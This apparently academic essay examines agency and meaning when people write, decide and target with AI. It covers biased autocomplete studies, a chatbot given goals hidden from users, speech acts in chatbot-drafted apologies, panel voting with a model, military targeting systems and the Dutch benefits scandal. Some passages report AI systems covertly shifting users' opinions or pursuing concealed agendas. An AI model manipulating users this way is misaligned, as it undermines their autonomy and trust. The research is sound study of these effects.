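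Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. The opinions of those who saw suggestions in favour of it shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments in a list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggested words. This comparison is less secure because these people were not a random group, but they were probably more likely to disagree with the suggestions to begin with, which would make a shift harder to detect.

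The second experiment measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand, so the researchers could see individuals change their minds about topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. By contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that in a classification task, a general warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone, though it did not stop them from following wrong suggestions while the AI was assisting. One possible reason for the difference is that a one-sided argument for standardised testing, unlike a wrong classification, may contain no mistake to look out for.

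Williams-Ceci's experiments measured only short-term effects and could not establish why opinions changed. People may infer what they think from what they have just written. This would reverse the standard account, in which beliefs come first and explain the action. They may adjust their stated opinion to be consistent with their essay. Or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards.

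For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written with a biased assistant, replaying the session on a screen as they talked. Suggestions appeared when the writer paused for a second or two, often before they had worked out what to say next. Writers began to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggestions instead of what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another disagreed with the assistant and wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions still influenced what the essay was about.

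Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The median writer with an assistant took a quarter of the essay from its suggestions but finished only about 10 per cent sooner than the median writer without one, partly because reading and judging the suggestions took time. The topics the assistants tended to suggest also took up more of the essays. Interviewees generally felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, although they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

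These essays pass Anscombe's test. A writer asked why she included the passage on harassment can answer that harassment is a real problem, and may well believe it. The test requires her to have a reason, wherever she got it. Taking a reason from outside does not necessarily reduce her agency either, since people often take reasons from friends and books. The pharmacist understood her own aim better after her coding agent's first version made her realise that she cared more about urgent messages than angry ones.

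It is hard to judge whether software has served a writer if its suggestions change her values or opinions. The formal account of delegation assumes that these stay the same while the system works. If they change, the essay may be poor by her original views but excellent by her new ones, and she will be satisfied with it. One of the writers recognised that the essay had moved away from an originally neutral position and was fine with that. The suggestions may have been persuasive for good reasons, or they may only have changed the standard by which the writer judged them.

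### A chatbot with hidden goals

Conversation gives software more opportunities to influence what a person does. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk to a chatbot called Day over an average of 26 days. Before each session, one language model used the full conversation history to write a profile of the participant and a set of goals, and a second model then talked with the participant. Day's strategy was either to pursue a topic in depth or to change the subject often. Participants learned about the goals only in an interview at the end.

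Half of the participants felt at times that the chatbot, Day, had its own agenda, mostly because it kept asking questions. Twelve acted on its suggestions. One went to a bookshop with his girlfriend after Day proposed it, and others stopped to meditate in the middle of a chat. Participants also influenced the conversation. They ended sessions they found annoying, answered questions with questions, and in some cases tried to confuse the chatbot. Yun and colleagues conclude that the participants and Day constructed agency together, turn by turn.

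The study is better evidence about how control felt than about who had it. The participants were mostly in their twenties. None of them talked to a version of Day without goals, so the study cannot show whether the goals changed how anyone acted. When they saw the goals, 11 of the 22 reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them, and some realised that it had only been following its strategy. Many still said that it "wanted" depth or "decided" to move on. Defenders of the attributive claim have this kind of habit in mind, but it does not show that Day had wants.

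The participants who suspected an agenda were right, but it is harder to say whose it was. One of Day's goals was to understand the roots of a participant's guilt. The researchers had intended Day to explore topics in depth, and the first model generated this goal from that instruction and the chat history. Probably no person had intended to ask her about guilt until the model produced the goal. Much like the woman leaving her gym, the researchers had chosen the general aim and left the means to software. The trip to the bookshop is simpler. The couple knew where they were going and could say why, so it was their intentional action even though the idea came from Day.

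### The division of deliberative labour

Relying on software they do not understand can also enable people to do more. Ferreira (2021), in *Inscrutable processes*, argues that people have always shared the work of deciding, much as they share other work, and calls this a "division of deliberative labour". A patient follows medical advice without a medical education, and a child avoids a hot stove because her parents told her to. Someone who does as she is told without knowing what justifies it is a "mere conformer", while a "knowing conformer" also understands the justification, but the child avoids getting burnt either way.

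His main example for AI is a bank manager who decides on business loans with the help of a program. The program sorts applicants by how closely they resemble past borrowers, and takes account of details such as customer reviews that a person could not weigh properly. Nobody may be able to explain why it puts a given applicant in a given category. The argument is roughly this:

1. People can reach a worthwhile end by following guidance they don't understand, provided that it reliably leads there.
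2. Many worthwhile ends are out of reach for people who rely only on their own understanding.
3. So people who refused all such guidance would be able to achieve less, and their agency would not benefit.

Ferreira assumes that the guidance works and says that we have to judge an inscrutable process by its results. This is difficult because the manager finds out whether his borrowers repay, but not whether the people he turned away would have. Ferreira also accepts that mere conformers handle new cases badly. A manager who notices that customer reviews count, but not how much, may draw the wrong conclusion from them. Some programs for diagnosing skin cancer treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because doctors more often put rulers next to lesions that turn out to be cancerous. Ferreira replies that people who reject a bad process also fail to reach their end, so they are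 not clearly better off. But a bad process can also do harm, since someone who trusts a false all-clear may wait longer to see a doctor than someone who had no test.

If an applicant asks why the bank refused her loan, the manager can say that the program put her in a high-risk category and that its categories are usually right. He has a reason, so he refused the loan intentionally, although he cannot say what makes her business risky. The parents know why the stove is dangerous, but perhaps nobody knows why the program rated her as it did. Zhang and Varshney would count this as a loss of agency. Ferreira's view seems more convincing for the bank, which can still do what it set out to do. His view is less satisfying for the applicant, who needs to know what to change before she applies again.

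Ferreira does not think the manager and the program act together. He writes that doing whatever a machine recommends is no more a collective action than gardening if the sun is out is a joint commitment with the weather. His argument is therefore compatible with the standard account and supports the view that software can extend one person's agency without sharing it.

The argument works best when people know what they want before they receive guidance and can check the result against it. The bank, for example, wants repayment whatever the program recommends. But someone writing about the death penalty with an AI assistant may be writing to find out what she thinks. If the suggestions change her opinion, she has no fixed goal to check the result against. Ferreira makes an exception for activities such as education, whose purpose is understanding, and forming an opinion seems to belong with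 these.

Personal agents handle both kinds of task, sometimes in the same email. A developer could have the agent show its user every message before sending it. The woman leaving her gym would then see the sentence about Portugal, and if she sent the email anyway, she would be lying intentionally. But like the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed, she would be asking herself whether she agreed with a draft instead of what she wanted to say, and she might approve a message she would never have thought of writing.

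## What gives meaning to words written with AI

Suppose Maya promised to help her friend Ruth move house and forgot. She asks a chatbot to write Ruth an apology, and it writes: "Hi Ruth, I'm so sorry I let you down on Saturday. I should have called. I'll come over and help you unpack next weekend." Maya changes "so sorry" to "really sorry", skims past the last sentence and sends the message.

Three things in this message could be called its meaning. Word meaning is what the words stand for in English. Speaker meaning is what a person wants to convey by using them. A speech act is what someone does in saying something, such as apologising or promising. In the philosopher J. L. Austin's terms, set out in *The Polite Liar* (2025), uttering a sentence is a "locutionary" act, apologising by uttering it is an "illocutionary" act, and winning Ruth round would be a "perlocutionary" act. All three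 kinds of meaning usually have the same source when people write their own apologies, but in Maya's message they can have different sources.

### What the sender intends

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1957 that to mean something is to intend an audience to respond in a certain way by recognising that very intention. On his account, Maya means that she is sorry if three conditions hold:

1. She intends Ruth to believe that she is sorry.
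2. She intends Ruth to recognise this intention.
3. She intends this recognition to be part of Ruth's reason for believing it.

The third condition separates telling someone something from letting them find it out. If Ruth came across Maya crying about the missed move, she would learn that Maya was sorry, but Maya would not have told her.

None of the conditions requires Maya to have chosen the words herself. She can meet all three with a printed card or with the chatbot's first sentence. She may not have thought about calling until she read the second sentence, but once she agrees with it she can mean it. She doesn't meet the conditions with the last sentence, because she never took in the offer to unpack and so had no intention for Ruth to recognise.

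*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) takes a related view about intentions. It argues that words have a definite meaning only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none, so the chatbot's draft means nothing by itself. In one of the paper's examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to fix what "bat" meant, even though the sports equipment reading makes better sense. Similarly, "I should have called" could mean that Maya should have phoned or that she should have visited.

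Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against the model rests partly on how it processes text. The model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and represents each as a vector, or list of numbers. "Bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, but only at the start. Later layers adjust the vector to the surrounding words, so the two kinds of bat end up with different ones. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because developers train models to predict tokens, a model that intends anything intends to predict the next token. This is a better argument, although a system can learn things in training that its developers didn't reward.

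Even if the argument succeeds for the draft, it doesn't apply to everything Ruth receives. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give a model's output an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. When Maya reads "called" as "phoned" and sends the sentence, she means it and no longer has to pretend. The sentence about unpacking is a harder case for them, because nobody intended anything in particular by it, yet Ruth will understand it and may leave her boxes until the weekend. They could answer that Maya's general intention to send a message in English is enough, but then specific intentions matter less than their examples suggest.

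### What the words refer to

Externalists about meaning hold that what a word refers to depends on its history and on the people who use it, and often not on what the speaker has in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which states that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. It was Kurt Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, the letters would not refer to anyone. Luke's words refer to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

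Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, because it has access to the form of language but not to the things language is about. Their argument set the terms for much of the early debate. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that training text is more than bare form, since its words already have histories that connect them to things. The two positions are partly compatible. Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn what words mean, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words it produces refer, and Luke's case suggests that a word can refer to something its user knows little about.

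Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied differently, locating some meaning in the relations between words. Someone who infers "A and B" from the separate claims A and B, and infers each claim from "A and B", arguably means "and" by the word joining them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit that switches on only when both of its inputs are on follows the same pattern but doesn't mean anything. Bender and Koller's premise is also out of date for many models, which developers now train on images as well as text.

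Externalists disagree about whether the producer of a word needs any intention for the word to refer. Saul Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as the person she got it from did. If she instead names her pet aardvark "Napoleon", she is no longer using the name to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that an implicit intention of the kind one would credit to a child may be enough, and leave open whether models have one. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop the requirement and propose, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye report, that a system's word can denote the dominant source of the training information associated with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might then be talking about a famous boxer.

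By the same reasoning, "Ruth" in the draft might refer to the woman in the Bible. Counting Maya's request as part of the word's history would be more sensible, because the chatbot took the name from her, and her use of it goes back to her friend.

Externalism explains why Ruth can understand the sentence about unpacking, since "unpack" has its English meaning whether or not anyone was thinking about boxes. But some of the message's meaning also depends on who sends it and when. "I" refers to Maya because she sends the message, and "next weekend" would be a different weekend if she waited a week to send it. We also can't tell from the history of the words whether Maya meant them or whether anyone has made a promise.

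### How the recipient responds

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead held that the meaning of a gesture lies in how it relates to another person's response and to the result of the gesture and response together. Rammert credits pragmatism for a version of this idea, in which an act gets its meaning from the next two acts. For example, someone's eye twinkles at a stranger. If the stranger twinkles back and the first person laughs, they are flirting. If the stranger looks away in embarrassment and the first person looks away too, it was a nervous twitch. Rammert extends this to machines. A flashing sign on a computer screen might be a fault, a routine suggestion to go on typing or a trace of spyware, and a user finds out which by responding to it.

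The account can explain how a sentence in the apology that nobody meant comes to matter. Ruth might write back, "Could you come on Sunday?", and Maya, puzzled by her own message, might answer, "Of course." Together they would then have turned the sentence into an offer. The account also covers Maya's exchange with the chatbot, which consists of three acts: her request, its draft and her decision to send it. If she had deleted the draft, it would have been only a rejected suggestion. The chatbot can take its turn without intending anything.

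However, Rammert writes both that people can only find out the meaning after the next two acts and that the interaction constitutes the meaning. The first claim is often true, but the second does not follow from it. If a person flirts with someone who looks away, and she then feels embarrassed, she was still flirting and not just twitching. It is also unclear why the sequence should stop at three acts. If Ruth accepts the apology and learns a month later that a chatbot wrote it, she may respond quite differently, and Rammert does not explain which response determines the meaning.

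Some speech acts do need a response. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023) points out that saying "I do" doesn't marry a person to someone who doesn't accept her. An apology seems to need less. Ruth has to receive and understand it, but Maya has apologised even if Ruth refuses to forgive her.

In her essay *Agency*, the political theorist Sharon Krause follows Hannah Arendt in taking the broader view that what people have done depends partly on how others interpret and respond to it. Krause once raised funds door to door in a wealthy white suburb with a young Black man she calls David. One evening he was late back to the car but would not run to it, because people would think he had stolen a television. Krause writes that, in his mind, arousing suspicion was part of running there. The example is good evidence that other people's responses can change what someone is able to do. But Krause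 also wants to say that the residents would have misjudged David, which requires that his running would have had a meaning that did not depend on them.

### What the sender owes

A commitment account focuses on the obligations that words create. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that assertions, promises and orders always generate commitments and entitlements between particular people. By sending the third sentence, Maya gives Ruth a right to expect a visit next weekend. If Maya stayed at home and explained that the chatbot had written that sentence, Ruth could fairly reply that Maya had sent it. Nobody could rely on promises if they bound only people who privately meant them. People who sign a lease without reading every clause are in much the same position as Maya.

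Intention still matters, though less than Grice claimed. If a thief had sent the message from Maya's phone, it would not oblige her to do anything for Ruth. Maya must deliberately present the words as her own, but she does not have to intend each commitment they contain. So in the sentence about unpacking, the word meaning comes from English, there is no speaker meaning, and Maya makes the promise by sending it. In the first sentence, the chatbot chose most of the words, but the speaker meaning and the apology are Maya's.

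The chatbot has not promised to unpack anything. *Empty Commitments* (2026) uses a similar rule to sort promises made by AI assistants. An assistant that asks "Want me to draft the reminder text?" has made a commitment of its own, but an email it drafts on the user's behalf contains no commitment by the assistant. In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) go further and argue that ChatGPT cannot promise or assert anything. Maya's case does not depend on that claim, since even a human secretary, who can make promises, doesn't make one to Ruth by typing Maya's letter. Löhr is mainly concerned with what chatbots say in their own right, and he argues that the usual approach of treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy leaves a gap in responsibility.

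An apology also expresses regret, and using a chatbot may matter more here. The Prindle Institute essay argues that composing the words is part of consoling, thanking or wooing someone, so a person who hands over the writing leaves out some of what gives the words their meaning. This seems too strong, since a plain "sorry" takes no composing, and a person who asks a friend to help her find the words has still apologised. More plausibly, the effort is evidence of regret. If so, Ruth may reasonably doubt the sincerity of an apology that took Maya no effort, even though it is still an apology.

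### What experiments measure

If effort is evidence, recipients should think less of a sender when they believe software did the writing. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, found this with short suggested replies. They had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue in a messaging app, which offered Google's suggestions to some of them at random. The suggestions made up 14.3 per cent of messages. The more people thought their partner was using them, the less cooperative they rated the partner, but their guesses correlated only weakly (0.22) with actual use. Actual use raised ratings of cooperation and closeness. The finding about actual use is more secure because chance determined who was offered suggestions, whereas people may have suspected partners they already disliked.

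Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested apologies in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. They asked 280 people to imagine getting a message from a friend called John after a neighbourhood event. Some saw a label stating that John had written parts of it with the help of AI. Participants then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| Message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
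| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm when he apologised or gave thanks. The small rises for boasting and blaming could be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens a message as evidence about the sender instead of counting against him. In another experiment, 119 people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write as John did. The score was

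warm / (warm + cold)

so that 0.5 means the message does not help to tell one from the other. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and exactly 0.50 with it.

GPT-4 had written all of John's messages, including the unlabelled ones, so the apologies were identical and the label changed only what people believed about how he had produced them. The study is good evidence about trust, but Khadpe and colleagues did not ask whether John had apologised, and a person can apologise without seeming warm. When asked why he had used AI, people most often said that he needed help finding the words, and few took it as a sign of bad character.

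Other studies suggest that the penalty is largest for personal messages. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports six studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues, in which 3,935 British participants judged people most harshly for using AI to write love letters, apologies and wedding vows, even when the users were honest about it and had good reasons. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant marked down an apology letter that was only 10 per cent AI, writing, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere."

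But recipients usually don't know. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans one of four emails, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application from a nanny. They told some readers that the sender had written it, some that AI had, and some that it could be either, and they told the rest nothing. On a standardised scale, the average impression of the sender was 0.39 when readers thought a person had written the email and −0.94 when they thought AI had. Readers who heard nothing about AI gave 0.43, practically the same as for a human writer. Those who knew that it could be either gave 0.13. If their impression was a weighted average of the two certain cases, the probability they gave to AI was

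p = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.2

Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, because 46 per cent of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who used AI once in two weeks may have written dozens of other messages without it, so one in five may not be an underestimate. They also report that in Glikson and Asscher's experiments (*AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*), people found AI-assisted apologies less sincere and were less willing to forgive, but that the effect was weaker when AI had only translated the message or corrected its grammar. Maya, by contrast, left the content to the chatbot and corrected the style herself.

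The largest recent study found that hidden assistance can increase trust. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 people in Britain write paragraphs on political issues and then edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI version only 23 per cent of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63 per cent of the time. In a later experiment, 802 readers received 20 pence for each paragraph and decided how much to give its author, who would get three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave 1.56 pence more on average when AI had helped. The paragraphs were political opinions, so the result may not apply to apologies, and people with more at stake might edit more.

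Readers who did not know about the AI also took the assisted paragraphs to express views 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, than the same writers' own paragraphs. Most writers said they would not want this, yet they had approved the text. On Grice's account, those readers misunderstood what the writers meant. On Mead's, whether they misunderstood depends on how the writers would respond if a reader answered the more extreme view. They might object, or they might find themselves defending it. The study could not distinguish between these accounts, because the readers never replied to the writers.

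## How institutions shape joint decisions

Maya could have deleted the sentence about unpacking before she sent her apology. An official who writes to a claimant usually has less freedom, because her office has already settled much of what she can decide and say. The benefits office sets the threshold and the time per file, and it also decides what the model optimises, which options appear on the caseworker's screen and who may overrule whom.

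### What the office settles in advance

The choice of what a model maximises can change which file gets checked. Suppose a student's file has an 80 per cent chance of containing a £50 overpayment, and a shopkeeper's has a 20 per cent chance of containing one of £1,000. A model that maximises the share of correct flags will put the student first, but one that maximises the money recovered will put the shopkeeper first, because his expected overpayment is £200 and the student's is £40.

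A caseworker's screen can rule out choices that the law allows. If it offers only "continue" and "stop", she cannot pay half the benefit while she waits for a document. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes the means of governing people, such as laws or algorithms, from the ways of using them, such as coercing, nudging or pre-empting. The caseworker could break a rule against part payments and defend herself later, but a screen without that option pre-empts the choice.

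Rules about overruling can also favour one result. Suppose the caseworker may stop a payment on her own but needs her supervisor's signature to let a flagged one continue. If she has four minutes per file, stopping the payment is easier, although nobody has told her to stop more payments.

Someone also has to fit the software into the office's work. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call these people integrators and argue that others overlook them when something goes wrong, because people commonly blame either a design fault or a user's error. In their example from codebreaking, the Japanese navy kept using the codeword "AF" for one location in 1942. The Americans broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water, and a Japanese message then reported the same about AF, which confirmed that Midway was the target. Müller and colleagues think that better training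 in how to use the codes would have prevented this. In the benefits office, an integrator might decide whether the caseworker sees the model's score before or after she reads a file. Seeing the score first could affect how she reads the file.

### A panel with two possible verdicts

An institution also needs a way to combine its members' opinions. Suppose the benefits office gives its hard cases to a panel of the caseworker, her supervisor and a model that answers yes or no. A claimant has left a £900 payment from her brother off her form. Under the rules, her benefit stops only if the money was income and she left it out deliberately. The caseworker thinks the money was wages and the claimant meant to hide it. The supervisor agrees that it was wages but thinks the claimant made an honest mistake. The model classifies the money as a gift, which is not income, and the omission as deliberate.

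| | Undeclared income? | Deliberate? | Stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisor | Yes | No | No |
| Model | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The payment continues by two votes to one if the panel votes directly on whether to stop it. If the panel instead votes on each condition and then applies the rule, the payment stops, even though only the caseworker supports stopping it. In *Judgment aggregation*, List (2012) calls these the conclusion-based and premise-based procedures. The pattern comes from a 1986 example by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges decide whether someone broke a contract.

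A third condition, for instance that the sum must be over £500, could widen the gap. Each member might reject a different condition, so that every condition passed by two votes to one. The premise-based procedure would then stop a payment that all three wanted to continue.

A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a theorem they had proved two years earlier. For questions connected in this way, no rule for combining opinions meets all four of these conditions:

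1. The rule works for every combination of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are complete and consistent.
2. The group's answers are always complete and consistent too.
3. The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
4. All members count equally.

The panel's table is enough to prove this for three voters. Conditions 3 and 4 mean that whether the panel accepts a statement depends only on its number of votes, and in the same way for every statement. Three statements have two votes each: the money was income, the omission was deliberate, and the payment should continue. If two votes are enough, the panel accepts all three and contradicts the rule. If two votes are not enough, condition 2 requires the panel to accept that the money was not income, that the omission was not deliberate and that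 the payment should stop, which also contradicts the rule.

So each procedure has a drawback. The premise-based one breaks condition 3 because it derives the verdict from votes on other questions. The conclusion-based one leaves the panel without an official view on the two conditions, and letting the supervisor decide alone breaks condition 4. The advantage of the premise-based procedure for a public office is that it can give the claimant, in its letter, reasons that a majority of the panel accepts.

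### Whether the decision belongs to the procedure

The procedure was one of several causes of the decision. The same opinions can lead to opposite verdicts under different procedures, but the votes matter too. Under the premise-based procedure, the payment would have continued if the supervisor had called the money a gift. Her vote was therefore decisive for a result she opposed, and if she had foreseen this, she might have voted against her own opinion. The managers also chose the procedure, which has no aims of its own.

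List and Pettit would attribute the decision to the group. *Group agency and supervenience* (2006) argues that a group's judgments depend on its members' judgments across many questions, so the members' views on one question do not generally determine the group's answer to it. On this view, the group decides through the procedure, much as a person decides by reasoning. However, the mismatch between the votes and the verdict does not show that there is a group agent, since a spreadsheet could combine three strangers' answers in the same way without making the strangers a group agent.

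The case for group agents rests on a separate argument. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that an agent must represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act on both. List then argues:

1. We cannot make sense of what some organised groups do without treating them as agents.
2. If we need to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.
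3. So we have a provisional reason to believe that these groups really are agents.

Economists model firms as agents that pursue profit, and political scientists model the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. Workers on strike do not form a group agent in this sense, because the agency remains with the individual workers.

A benefits office's behaviour is harder to explain by its managers' aims if the managers all leave and their successors pursue the same policy for twenty years. That continuity would be some evidence that the office has goals of its own. A critic could reply that each successor inherited the same instructions and wanted to keep her job, so that talk of the office's goals is only a convenient summary. The argument for institutional goals is stronger for a long-lived institution than for a panel that meets once.

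The model is also probably not a member of the group. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) requires members to intentionally go along with a spokesperson or a constructed voice, so that the group can make and keep commitments. The model cannot do this. The office could decide the third seat's vote by tossing a coin and still get the votes in the table, so the model seems closer to a part of the procedure.

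### Groups as a kind of AI

List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is people instead of electronics. If agency depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, both groups and machines can have it. List rejects the attributive claim because he thinks that successfully interpreting something as an agent is evidence of its agency, not what makes it an agent. By his conditions, the model that scores benefit files is probably just a tool, since it does nothing in pursuit of a goal. An AI agent that writes to a gym to save its user money comes closer to meeting those conditions.

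He also points out that people are often parts of the groups they belong to, but typically only cause what an AI system does. This supports the constitutive claim. If the office is an agent, the caseworker's vote, the supervisor's vote and the model's output are all parts of its decision, while the developers' work is only a cause of that output. But if the office is an agent and stops the payment, then one agent has performed the whole action, which distributed agency denies. A defender could answer that the office acts only through its staff and software, so it is not an additional party. Then the action has one agent and many contributors, which is a less radical claim than that the action belongs to the interaction.

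### Software that helps to choose targets

Armies already use software in decisions that involve many people. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews programs that inform decisions to use force but do not fire weapons themselves. Some organise data about a situation or predict what will happen next, and others recommend what to do. Officially, a person always makes the final decision.

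The main attractions are speed and volume. The American system Maven finds possible targets in drone footage and other data. A senior targeting expert told Bloomberg that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. His review may not have become worse, since the software may have taken over slow searching he used to do himself. But he described his part as "Accept. Accept. Accept", and on the ResQu measure a person whose decisions simply follow a machine's output contributes nothing.

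The most detailed reports concern Israel's war in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine, which interviewed people from the Israeli military, a system called Lavender scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. For the first two weeks, intelligence staff checked samples of the list, but they stopped after finding that it was about 90 per cent accurate. From then on, they reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that accuracy, about 100 of every 1,000 people on the list would be there by mistake, and checking their sex would not catch the men among them.

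The Israeli military denies this account. It said in June 2024 that its systems only help analysts cross-reference intelligence and that human analysts always identify the targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not independently verify the reports. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an analyst who approves a name after 20 seconds has technically identified a target.

If the reports are accurate, much of the effect came from the army's rules. Before the war, only senior commanders could count as human targets. Once it began, the army extended this to any suspected operative and accepted more civilian deaths in each attack. A person's score could now lead to an air strike even if that person was not a senior commander. The Israeli military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. An Israeli colonel said that, for the first time, the army could find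 new targets faster than it could attack them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues, thinks that faster analysis could help commanders follow the law and reduce the risk to civilians. An army that saves an hour searching for targets could spend it checking them. Whether it does so depends on its orders and on how it judges its officers. One source told +972 that the military judged staff by how many targets they produced.

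### When a person's presence is not control

Keeping a human in the loop has become a common way to regulate decisions made with algorithms, in armies and elsewhere. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) distinguishes people in the loop, who must authorise an attack, from people on the loop, who supervise a system and may have only a short time to veto its actions. When people are off the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The difference between approving and vetoing can matter little in practice, because operators of some air defence systems have only seconds to do either.

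Bode argues that agency in such cases is distributed, meaning that it emerges from the interaction between people and machines and cannot be explained by looking at each separately. She also places these arrangements on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more for the machine's. The spectrum does not fit well with her first claim because it compares the shares of two parties. It also leaves out the commanders, who hold some of what looks like the machine's agency if they allow 20 seconds per target.

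In a statement to a United Nations meeting in Geneva in June 2026, Bode (2026) used the term "nominal human control" for situations in which people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. They may then rely too heavily on the system and miss its mistakes. She recommended that users be able to check a system's output against other intelligence, challenge it, and report problems to its developers. She also wanted armies to keep records and use them to pass concerns up the chain of command.

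These measures address a lack of information better than a lack of time. An analyst cannot compare several sources in 20 seconds, so an army that followed the advice would have to approve fewer targets or employ more analysts. Bode acknowledges that the measures depend on the organisation being open to criticism.

Governments have so far agreed on something much vaguer. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who approved a whole campaign would satisfy this version, even if nobody looked at the individual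 targets. Neither country has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The 20-second checks in Gaza would comply with either version, because a person was reportedly involved each time.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal brought down the government. Most of the families had low incomes, and the accusations fell disproportionately on ethnic minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

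The Dutch tax authorities used a risk model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and that Amnesty's researchers found applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores. Deleting this input might not have removed the disparity. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that an apparently neutral feature, such as a postcode, can correlate with nationality or ethnicity and so act as a proxy for it.

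An inaccurate application is not necessarily fraudulent, since a parent may misjudge how many hours of childcare she will need. Officials reviewed high-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them what had raised a score, which made it harder to dismiss the suspicion. People, not the model, then treated errors as fraud.

The recovery rules then turned small errors into large debts. The authorities read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. Someone who had received €9,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay the full amount. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading until 2019. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* describes a student with three children under six who received a bill for more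 than €100,000 and spent nine years dealing with the consequences.

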